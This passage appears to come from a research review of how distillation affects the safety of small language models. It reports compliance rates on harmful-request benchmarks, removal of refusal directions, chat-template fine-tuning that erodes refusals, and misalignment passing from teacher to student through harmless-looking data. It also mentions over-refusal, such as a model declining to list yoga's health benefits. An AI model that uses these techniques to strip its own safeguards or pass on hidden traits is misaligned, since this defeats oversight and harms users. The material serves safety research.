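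Two studies on retraining these models give further baseline figures in English. In *COSMO-RL* (2025), the 70B student gave harmful responses to 21.8% of requests from HarmBench and 62.0% of those from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. The paper gives no comparable figures for Llama 3.3 70B, so these results show how safe the student is but not how distillation changed its safety.

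*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives the 1.5B student a score of 50.24%, where lower is better. The score is the average of its harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and its over-refusal rate on XSTest. A model that refused everything would score 25%, and one that answered everything would score 75%, so the average alone is hard to interpret. The student's average harmful-response rate was at most 67%, which it would reach only if it refused none of the safe prompts. Safety retraining cut the 8B student's score by more than half, to 19.09%, so it began above 38%.

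### Refusing after reasoning

An ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply early, since the first words of its answer are often "Sorry" or "Sure". A reasoning model can write hundreds of words before its answer, and may settle on refusal or compliance at any point in them. Zhou and colleagues found that the R1 models usually refused if their reasoning included both a safety concern and a conclusion that the request was unsafe. The models answered if their reasoning included no safety concern.

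Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the outcome. They gave four reasoning models, including the 7B and 8B students, 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of reasoning per prompt and then five answers from each chain. An automatic evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each prompt, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of all 25 scores. They also calculated the standard deviation of the five scores from each chain and averaged those five results. They then averaged both figures over all the prompts and compared them.

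If two of the five chains always lead to compliance and the other three always lead to refusal, the standard deviation is 0.49 over all 25 answers but zero within each chain. The model's choice then depends entirely on which chain it wrote.

All four models had prompts close to this pattern, and fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the variation on average. Some reduction would occur by chance, because each chain has only five answers. If every answer were a coin flip, the figure would fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. For these prompts it fell to near zero, which would almost never happen with coin flips.

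The researchers then looked for the point at which the outcome was settled. They chose 32 prompts on which the reasoning made nearly all the difference, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from there. In the 8B student, the variation often disappeared after the first sentence. (In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with documented safety training, it fell more gradually.)

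One of the prompts asked for instructions on identity theft with stolen credit cards. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the 8B student's average compliance score over 15 attempts was 0.98. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. The same openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the 7B student, which has a different base model but learned from the same DeepSeek data. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the teacher, but they suggest that both students picked up the association from it.

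The mathematics data may have contributed. A sample solution from the distillation data, printed by Guo and colleagues, begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", much like the opening that led to compliance. Once its reasoning starts that way, a student trained on hundreds of thousands of solved problems may respond to a harmful request as it would to another problem. But the pattern is not reliable, since another opening, about trying to figure out how to educate someone on identity theft, scored only 0.18 in the 8B student and 0.58 in the 7B.

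A model's reasoning can also cause harm, even when its final answer is safe. Zhou and colleagues judged the 70B student's reasoning and final answers separately. On AirBench, the reasoning was safe 40.4% of the time and the answers 46.0%. On the code interpreter test, the figures were 35.0% and 43.2%. When asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, an R1 model listed phishing and attacks on suppliers in its reasoning, then refused. Anyone running the model on their own computer can read that reasoning.

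A tester therefore has to decide whether to count the reasoning as part of the response, and this choice can change a safety score more than distillation did in most of these comparisons. Without its external filter, DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 58.0% of HarmBench requests when the testers hid its reasoning and 35.0% when they included it.

### Whether the students recognise harmful requests

A model may comply with a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because its training never linked harmful requests to refusal. Researchers cannot tell which from its outputs alone, so they also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

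Tsatsos trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, on the base models from which the 7B, 8B, 14B and 32B students started. For a prompt with activations $x$, a probe computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from prompts labelled safe or unsafe. A higher score means the prompt looks more harmful. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, and tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. He then applied the probes unchanged to the distilled students.

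The metric was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Size | Base model | Student, with the base model's probe | Student, with a probe of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The probes worked about as well after distillation as before it. They could still separate most harmful requests from harmless ones using the students' activations, even though neither the students nor their base models had any documented safety training. The models must have learned this distinction mainly in pretraining, and distillation on 800,000 examples, mostly of mathematics and code, did not remove it.

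Distillation changed the activations. Tsatsos found that, in each model, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30° to 35°. If the turn were the only change and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Movement at right angles to $w$ does not affect a probe's output, which may explain the difference. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the change does not seem specific to the representation of harm.

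The probes partly detect requests that merely sound harmful. On OR-Bench prompts, their AUC ranged from 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models, while a text-only classifier reached 0.640. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the students. Tsatsos did not measure whether the models refused, so a high AUC shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

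Yamaguchi and colleagues tested something closer to behaviour. They averaged a model's activations on prompts that it consistently refused, subtracted the average for prompts that it consistently answered, and called the result the refusal direction. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction scaled to length one and $a$ the model's activations, removing it gives

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

Removing the direction made all four reasoning models, including the 7B and 8B students, comply with more harmful requests. The two students therefore had some internal basis for refusing, despite no documented safety training. Removal worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so the direction probably represents more than refusal.

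The results for these smaller students are consistent with models that often detect harm but have only a weak, easily diverted tendency to refuse. Neither study examined the 70B student, the one that had safety training before distillation. Its extra compliance on the code interpreter test could come from weaker detection of harm or from a weaker link between detection and refusal.

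## Recent small models with and without documented safety training

In 2025 Alibaba used distillation to make most of the small chat models in its Qwen3 family. The same year, OpenAI released a small open model that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. These and other developers vary widely in how much they report about their safety data and tests.

### Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the largest Qwen3 models: SFT on long reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, more SFT so that the model can also answer without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Qwen3-8B skipped all four stages and was trained first on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, then on a larger model's token probabilities through on-policy distillation. This took about a tenth of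 the computing time of the four-stage training.

Qwen3-32B, one of the two possible teachers for the on-policy step, refuses most harmful requests. But Alibaba's account of the distillation does not describe the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many called for a refusal.

The word "alignment" does not necessarily indicate safety training here. In the last stage of training for the large models, "preference alignment" means making answers more helpful, engaging and natural in style. The benchmarks that Alibaba lists as alignment tasks for the finished chat models cover instruction-following, conversation and writing, and none of them measures refusal.

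OpenAI gives much more detail in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. On OpenAI's older test of forbidden content, gpt-oss-20b gave safe answers at least 94.7% of the time in every category. On a harder test with longer, more realistic conversations, its rate of safe answers ranged from 65.6% for non-violent crime to 95.1% for extremism.

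Those tests compare gpt-oss-20b only with other OpenAI models. OpenAI chose not to train the model's reasoning directly, because penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. The reasoning can therefore contain language that breaks OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI advises developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the same 2,446 prompts. On a compliance scale of 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.484 and gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.228. The two distilled DeepSeek students in the experiment scored higher, at 0.621 and 0.645. The ranking fits the documentation, since gpt-oss-20b complied least and is the only model with explicit safety training.

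However, about 1,000 of the prompts came from OR-Bench, whose requests sound harmful but are mostly safe to answer. A low average can therefore reflect over-refusal as well as caution. If the two models had behaved identically on the other prompts, Qwen3-8B would have needed to score about 0.63 higher on the OR-Bench prompts to produce the whole gap. That seems like a large difference, but the published averages don't rule it out. gpt-oss-20b also judged the answers, although its scores were close to those of another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on a sample of 200 answers.

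### Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3

Among the other recent releases, *Olmo 3* has unusually complete safety documentation, with public training data and safety scores for each stage of training. Its tests include XSTest, WildGuardTest (1,725 items) and a set of 400 disguised requests. The WildGuard classifier labels the answers on all three, which is a weakness because the training data included WildGuardMix, from the same project. The models may therefore have learned the kind of refusal that this classifier recognises best.

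Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Google filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text and removed unsafe or toxic answers from the later training data. The report lists five kinds of content the models should not produce, including hate speech and dangerous instructions, and mentions further safety measures during training without describing them. Filtering out toxic answers stops a model from copying them but doesn't teach it to refuse. Google explains only one use of refusals, which is to reduce factual errors by training the model to decline when it might otherwise make something up.

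Google tested the models without external filters and found "minimal policy violations" at every size, with few unjustified refusals. It gives dozens of scores for mathematics, code and translation, but no numbers for violations or refusals, so readers can't check whether the 2.3-billion-parameter model is as safe as the 31-billion one, or compare either with another developer's model.

*SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, which also made Zephyr. Its developers trained it on 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, some of it written by DeepSeek-R1. Where they lacked reasoning examples for a kind of conversation, they took prompts from existing datasets and had Qwen3-32B answer them. They tracked progress in mathematics, code, general reasoning, instruction-following and languages other than English. The post doesn't mention any safety data or safety tests.

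For preference training in reasoning mode, Hugging Face marked Qwen3-32B's answers as preferred and those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. As with Zephyr's preference data, nobody scored the answers for harm. But if some prompts were harmful, these pairs could have taught refusal by accident, because Qwen3-32B usually refuses such prompts and a much weaker model may not. The existing datasets that Hugging Face mixed in may also contain safety examples. The lack of any mention of safety is therefore weaker evidence of missing safety training than the Zephyr developers' statement that they had not considered safety.

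### Plain harmful requests to 59 small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on 59 chat models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, which allows comparison between developers. They revised the study for a security conference in November 2026, adding newer models. Each model received 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories, and HarmBench's judge labelled the answers. Most of the study concerns disguised requests, but the researchers also sent each question in plain form.

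Twenty-two of the 59 models answered more than half of the plain questions. The results below are for some newer models and two larger ones that the researchers added for comparison.

| Model | Plain harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% |
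| SmolLM2 360M | 52.9% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 18.6% |

With 70 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 20% is about 9 percentage points, so the order of the safer models means little. Three of the categories are legal, financial and health advice, which many developers allow. A model that answered all 15 of those questions and refused everything else would score 21%. A policy of allowing such advice could therefore explain the low rates in the table, but not the higher rates of SmolLM2 and the smaller StableLM.

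A high rate is also weak evidence of how useful the answers were. When asked how to hurt someone, one version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, repeated generic phrases about using a sharp object. Wang and colleagues found that harmful answers from most of the less safe model families were highly repetitive, while those from the two larger models were not.

The Qwen3 models do fairly well on this test for models with so little documented safety training. They did much worse on one of Alibaba's own tests, which used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised requests. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one judge rated only 43.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers in reasoning mode as safe, and another rated 59.0% as safe. Distillation may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests when they are worded plainly but not when the wording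 changes, much as Kim and Kim's student models refused less reliably on one benchmark than on another. The different judges and questions could also explain much of the difference.

### Whether size is the cause

Small models might be less safe simply because they are small. A model with fewer parameters could struggle to learn both how to answer and when not to. Wang and colleagues concluded that size matters little, because across the 59 models its rank correlation with the average compliance rate was only 0.11. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean that larger models always complied more.)

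That average combines plain questions with 11 kinds of disguised ones, and size seems to have opposite effects on the two. Larger models understand complicated prompts better, which can make some disguises more effective against them. On plain questions, the larger models did better. Two of the 18 models with at least 2 billion parameters answered more than half of the plain questions, compared with 20 of the 41 smaller models.

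Much of this advantage probably comes from who made the models. Half of the 18 larger models belong to the Gemma, Qwen and MiniCPM families, whose smaller members also refused most plain questions, with one exception. Another four are Microsoft's Phi models. Six of the 20 small models that failed are versions of TinyLlama. Within families, compliance did not change consistently with size. As models got larger, it fell in Qwen3, rose in the first SmolLM series (from 48.6% to 71.4%) and barely changed in Llama 3.2.

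The StableLM 2 models provide the strongest evidence that size matters, since the 12B model answered 18.6% of the plain questions and the 1.6B chat model answered 75.7%. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that larger models absorb safety training more fully. But they also acknowledged that models in the same family often differ in undisclosed ways, including their training data, so the 12B model may have had more safety training.

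OpenAI's two open models are a better comparison, because OpenAI describes the same safety training for both. Averaged over the 11 categories of OpenAI's harder test, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 88.2% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 84.8%, a difference of 3.4 points for a sixfold difference in size. The smaller model did better in three categories. Both models, however, are larger than any of the 59.

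Changing the training at a fixed size can have a much larger effect. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of plain questions after SFT, and a version with an added DPO stage answered 45.7%. In another model, H2O-Danube, the DPO version scored 10 points higher in one generation and about the same in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference data focused on helpfulness can weaken refusals learned during SFT. The mixed H2O-Danube results suggest that the effect depends on the preference data rather than on DPO itself.

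Safety data can also make a small model much safer. The 1.5B DeepSeek student complied with an average of 28.9% of plain and disguised requests across all 12 tests. Two other 1.5B students whose distillation data included reasoning about safety complied with 6.7% and 1.6%. The Qwen team used further reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-4B's share of safe answers from 43.8% to 83.4% without making it refuse more often. Models of these sizes can evidently learn to behave much more safely than they did after their original training, so lack of capacity can't be the main reason for their earlier results.

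General knowledge, measured by scores on the MMLU test, was the strongest predictor of compliance with plain questions, ahead of model size and training methods. Its rank correlation with compliance was −0.71, so more knowledgeable models tended to comply less. The correlation for the amount of pretraining data was −0.49. Knowledge may help a model recognise a harmful question, but it is just as plausible that developers with the money to train a knowledgeable small model also pay for safety data. A survey of finished models cannot separate these explanations.

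### Anthropic's claim about distilled models

In February 2026 the safety of distilled models became part of a commercial and political dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It wrote that models distilled this way "lack necessary safeguards" and, more cautiously in the same paragraph, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It cited this risk, among others, to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

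Most of the evidence in Anthropic's post concerns who collected the answers and how. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests. It said the companies asked mainly for reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It reported no safety tests of models trained on the answers, so the post contains no evidence of how often such models comply with harmful requests.

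The prediction is still reasonable, though limited, because coding prompts produce few refusals for a student model to copy, and any filters that run outside Claude would not carry over to it.

A student model does not start with its teacher's safeguards, so it cannot retain them. Whether it ends up with any depends largely on what its developer does besides distillation. DeepSeek's safety training for R1, for instance, used its own reward model and did not depend on copying refusals from Claude.

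A developer can also distil restrictions on purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents and party leaders, and thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those topics. A developer that wanted its model to refuse requests for weapons or malware could collect examples of such refusals in the same way.

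Testing Anthropic's claim would require sending the same harmful requests to two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Only the accused companies could supply both versions. Their models are also far larger than the small ones compared here, whose teacher models mostly came from their own developers or from other open releases.

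## A controlled test: distilling safety-trained students on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues tested three small chat models before and after distilling them on harmless instructions. Surveys of finished models don't allow this comparison because they include no earlier version of each student. The models refused most harmful requests at first, and all three complied with more afterwards. The size of the increase depended heavily on whether the training used the chat template.

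### Three students, one dataset and two formats

The students were the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each learned from a larger chat model of its own family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each student trained eight times over, using LoRA, on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a Databricks set of everyday instructions and answers. Half of the loss came from Dolly's reference answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities.

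The researchers trained each student in two formats, the model's usual chat template and a plain-text version. The plain-text version left out the special tokens and presented each task under the heading "Instruction", much as Alpaca's developers had done. They tested every student with the chat template because most people use chat models that way.

For HarmBench, another model wrote five prompts for each of 320 harmful behaviours, so the rates below are not comparable with Zephyr's, which came from direct requests. The table leaves out JailbreakBench because the researchers describe its 200 prompts as harmful, but only half of them are.

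| Harmful compliance | Before | Distilled without chat template | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, AdvBench | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, AdvBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
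| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 0.0% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

With the chat template, compliance rose in all nine rows. These students refused harmful requests before distillation, so distillation eroded their safety training, whereas Zephyr lacked safety training. Gemma's rise of 35 points is far too large to be an effect of the random seed, but the rises for Llama and Qwen on SORRY-Bench could be, since they are smaller than the nine-point difference between two of Fraser and colleagues' training runs.

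Llama's HarmBench results are less certain than they look, because both come from a single training objective and Budathoki and colleagues also tried two others. With reverse KL, which averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, Llama complied with 12.6% of the prompts after training without the template and 26.6% after training with it. Combining the two kinds of KL gave 12.5% and 26.4%. Distillation with the chat template therefore probably doubled Llama's compliance rate rather than tripling it, and distillation without the template may not have raised it.

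The extra runs support the main finding. They give ten comparisons of the two formats across the three models on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, and the student trained with the chat template complied more in all ten.

### What the students gained

Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. They averaged the scores over four sets of instructions.

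| Average ROUGE-L | Before | Distilled without chat template | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

Distillation with the chat template brought larger gains in ROUGE-L as well as larger losses of refusals. But ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer resembles the reference, and an answer can be helpful without resembling it. Much of the average gain may come from learning the length and style of Dolly's answers. Gemma's score rose from 18.4 to 28.6 on held-out Dolly questions, one of the four sets. On the Vicuna questions, another of the sets, all three students scored slightly lower after distillation with the chat template than before it.

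Mixing the two formats gave Gemma most of the ROUGE-L gain with a smaller loss of safety than using the chat template throughout. When half of the examples used the chat template, its ROUGE-L score reached 29.6, about 90% of the way from the plain-text result to the full chat-template one. Its SORRY-Bench compliance was 38.9%, about 60% of the way between the same two results but still more than twice the rate before distillation.

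### Distillation compared with SFT alone

The test also included students trained on Dolly with SFT and no teacher. Several of these results are unreliable. Some AdvBench and JailbreakBench rates appear to be fractions printed among percentages, and the plain-text Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another. The chat-template results on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench don't have these problems.

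| Harmful compliance after training with the chat template | SFT alone | SFT and teacher probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 31.9% | 30.8% |

In four of the five rows, adding a teacher made almost no difference. The exception is Llama on HarmBench, where the other two objectives gave about 26%, much closer to the SFT result. Most of the erosion therefore seems to come from further training on Dolly in the chat format rather than from distillation itself. Ordinary fine-tuning is well known to cause the same kind of loss.

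### The student's template or a matching pair

Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's template. To test this, they formatted the same examples differently for the student and the teacher.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain text | Chat template | 11.4% | 16.9% |
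| Chat template | Plain text | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.8% | 51.4% |

In the runs that used the chat template, students lost many refusals only when the teacher used it too. When the student used it with a plain-text teacher, compliance rose by only 1.3 points for Llama and 2.3 for Gemma. These results fit matched chat templates as the main cause better than the student's template alone. The researchers also call matched templates the main source of the damage, in the same passage as the claim about the student's template.

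The result is puzzling because Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench after SFT with the chat template and no teacher. A chat-template student with a plain-text teacher still gets half of its loss from the same answers in the same format, yet it barely changed. Perhaps the mismatched teacher kept the student close to its original behaviour, or perhaps the student learned little overall. Usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

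The teachers' own training might explain part of the pattern. The experiment's description presents them as standard chat models, but one table lists them as fine-tuned, and their usefulness scores suggest the table is right. The Llama teacher scored 30.4, close to the 30.3 that the standard Llama 3.1 8B chat model scored after fine-tuning on Dolly and well above the 20.2 it scored before.

Such fine-tuning would have made the Gemma teacher much less safe. In a separate test, SFT on Dolly with the chat template raised the 9B model's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If that model was the teacher, it had already stopped refusing many harmful requests in the chat format when the student learned from its probabilities. In plain text, it may have behaved more like the original model and moved the student back toward refusing. The paper gives too little detail about the teachers to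 confirm this.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model most in the format used for training. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on school mathematics problems and tested it on 400 harmful requests. When they used the same plain chat template for training and testing, the share of requests that drew the most harmful kind of answer rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. When they trained in Alpaca's text format and tested in the chat template, the share was only 4.92%. When they used Alpaca's format for both, it rose from 16.25% to 57.50%.

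The students trained on plain text by Budathoki and colleagues followed a similar pattern. In the chat template, they seemed to have kept their refusals. In plain text, SORRY-Bench compliance was much higher than it had been in the same format before distillation:

| SORRY-Bench compliance, tested in plain text | Before | Distilled in plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
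| Gemma | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Distillation in plain text therefore weakened refusals too, but mostly in cases the main tests did not cover. The HarmBench results are more mixed, with rises of 17.1 points for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen, and a fall of 2.1 for Llama.

The students trained with the chat template also complied more in plain text, so a match between training and testing formats can't be the whole explanation. The damage spread more easily from the chat template to plain text than the other way. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the markers for user and assistant turns are closely tied to refusal, so training on harmless answers after those markers weakens the tie. In tests that removed individual markers, no single marker accounted for the effect in all three models.

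They suggest distilling in plain text and deploying the student with its chat template. This could help a company that controls the format of every request. It would protect an open model much less, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the template out.

### How the refusal direction moved

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for changes inside the students, using a refusal direction like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues removed from two of the DeepSeek students. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified such a direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It runs from a model's average activations on harmless requests to its average on harmful ones. Adding the difference between the two averages to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example,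 declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

Budathoki and colleagues computed the direction in each student before and after distillation. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if it has turned by 90°. They also measured the gap between the average harmful and harmless prompts along each model's own direction. This gap is the distance between the two averages, because the direction runs from one to the other.

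| Model | Format of distillation | Cosine with original direction | Approximate angle | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain text | 0.97 | 14° | +2% |
| Llama | Chat template | 0.75 | 41° | −9% |
| Gemma | Plain text | 0.99 | 8° | −4% |
| Gemma | Chat template | 0.53 | 58° | −52% |
| Qwen | Plain text | 0.99 | 8° | −7% |
| Qwen | Chat template | 0.54 | 57° | −30% |

The direction turned much more after training with the chat template, which also caused the larger loss of refusals in the main tests. But the researchers took their harmless prompts from Dolly, which the students had just trained on. That training could have moved the average for harmless prompts and turned the direction even if the model's response to harmful requests had stayed the same. The plain-text students would show less of this effect because the researchers measured activations in the chat template.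 Repeating the measurement with harmless prompts from another dataset would test this explanation.

A model may also still recognise harm after the direction has turned. Tsatsos's probes still worked in the DeepSeek students after a turn of 30° to 35°, and directions unrelated to safety had turned about as far. Budathoki and colleagues report no check on unrelated directions, and the gap between the averages doesn't account for how widely prompts scatter around each one. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the direction is found, so a comparison at a fixed layer may miss it.

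*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction also drifts during ordinary instruction fine-tuning, and that limiting the drift reduces the loss of safety. The second finding is better evidence that the drift matters, because it comes from changing the drift rather than only observing it.

Budathoki and colleagues added the original direction to the students distilled in plain text and tested them on 40 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Compliance fell from six requests to two for Llama, from three to none for Gemma and from five to none for Qwen. They did not check whether the students now refused harmless requests too, as Arditi and colleagues' models had. They also did not add the direction to the students that had lost the most refusals, which would have been a more informative test.

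Removing the direction from the chat-template students raised compliance from 25.0% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% for Qwen, so both had kept part of a working refusal mechanism. Llama's compliance fell, but nine of its 40 answers had become repetitive or irrelevant, and the judge counted those as not complying.

Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and declining a task beyond the model's abilities. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can represent a request as harmful separately from deciding to refuse it. The direction measured from SORRY-Bench and Dolly may mix the representation of harm with the decision to refuse, so its movement doesn't show which one distillation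 changed.

### Harmless answers from an unsafe teacher

If the Gemma teacher had already lost many of its refusals, it might have passed that loss on to its student even though the prompts were harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer directly. The researchers weakened the refusals of two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B, to several degrees. Each version answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000, and the researchers trained a separate student of the same family on each set of answers. They then tested teachers and students on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

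| Qwen teacher's compliance | Qwen student's compliance | Llama teacher's compliance | Llama student's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (not weakened) | 6% | 1% (not weakened) | 2% |
| 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

To measure how much of the teacher's change reached the student, Konig and colleagues divided one rise in compliance by the other:

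$$\tau = \frac{H(S_{\text{weak}}) - H(S_{\text{control}})}{H(T_{\text{weak}}) - H(T_{\text{original}})}.$$

Here $S_{\text{control}}$ is the student of the original teacher. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, $\tau$ is $(60-6)/(92-4)$, or 0.61, so about three-fifths of the teacher's change carried over to its student. For the corresponding Llama teacher, $\tau$ is 0.32, though 19% of that teacher's answers were gibberish. The Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly all harmful requests, while the Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teacher did.

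With only 100 requests, small differences could be due to chance, but the largest are clear. The 95% confidence interval is 49.7% to 69.4% for the least safe Qwen student and 2.8% to 12.5% for the control student.

The compliance of Konig and colleagues' control students was within two points of their teachers', so training on harmless answers from a safe teacher did little damage here. Budathoki and colleagues' students also trained on harmless data, but they lost refusals. They trained for longer and on more examples, and Dolly's reference answers came from outside their model family. The control students learned from answers in a style very close to their own.

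It is less clear that the signal was hidden. Konig and colleagues removed repetitive and failed answers but did not screen the rest for signs of weakened refusals. A teacher that rarely refuses may also give fewer warnings and agree more readily when it answers harmless prompts, and a student could learn these habits from the visible text. They also did not test a teacher weakened in a way unrelated to refusal, a control they acknowledge would be needed to attribute the transfer to refusal itself.

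### Whether the teacher or the data carries the trait

When a student trains on a teacher's text, the teacher supplies both the data and the behavior to imitate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by training students on the teacher's token probabilities for text from other sources. The teachers gave harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport. The researchers counted how often students gave coherent but misaligned answers, which is a different fault from complying with harmful requests.

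The student, Llama 3.1 8B, started at 6.7%, and its teachers averaged 83.3%. The student reached 57.6% after supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers that another model had screened for misalignment. Matching the teacher's full token probabilities on such answers raised this to 71.5%. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers, gave 67.2%.

Training on mathematics data transferred less of the misalignment, but still some. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions supplied with the problems gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The teacher wrote none of those solutions, so inspecting the text could not have revealed the problem. Learning from an aligned teacher also reversed the effect, returning misaligned students almost to their original level of misalignment.

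*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* offers a mathematical reason why the content of the data matters so little. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and further training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters and the loss is squared error, the student's step is approximately

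$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

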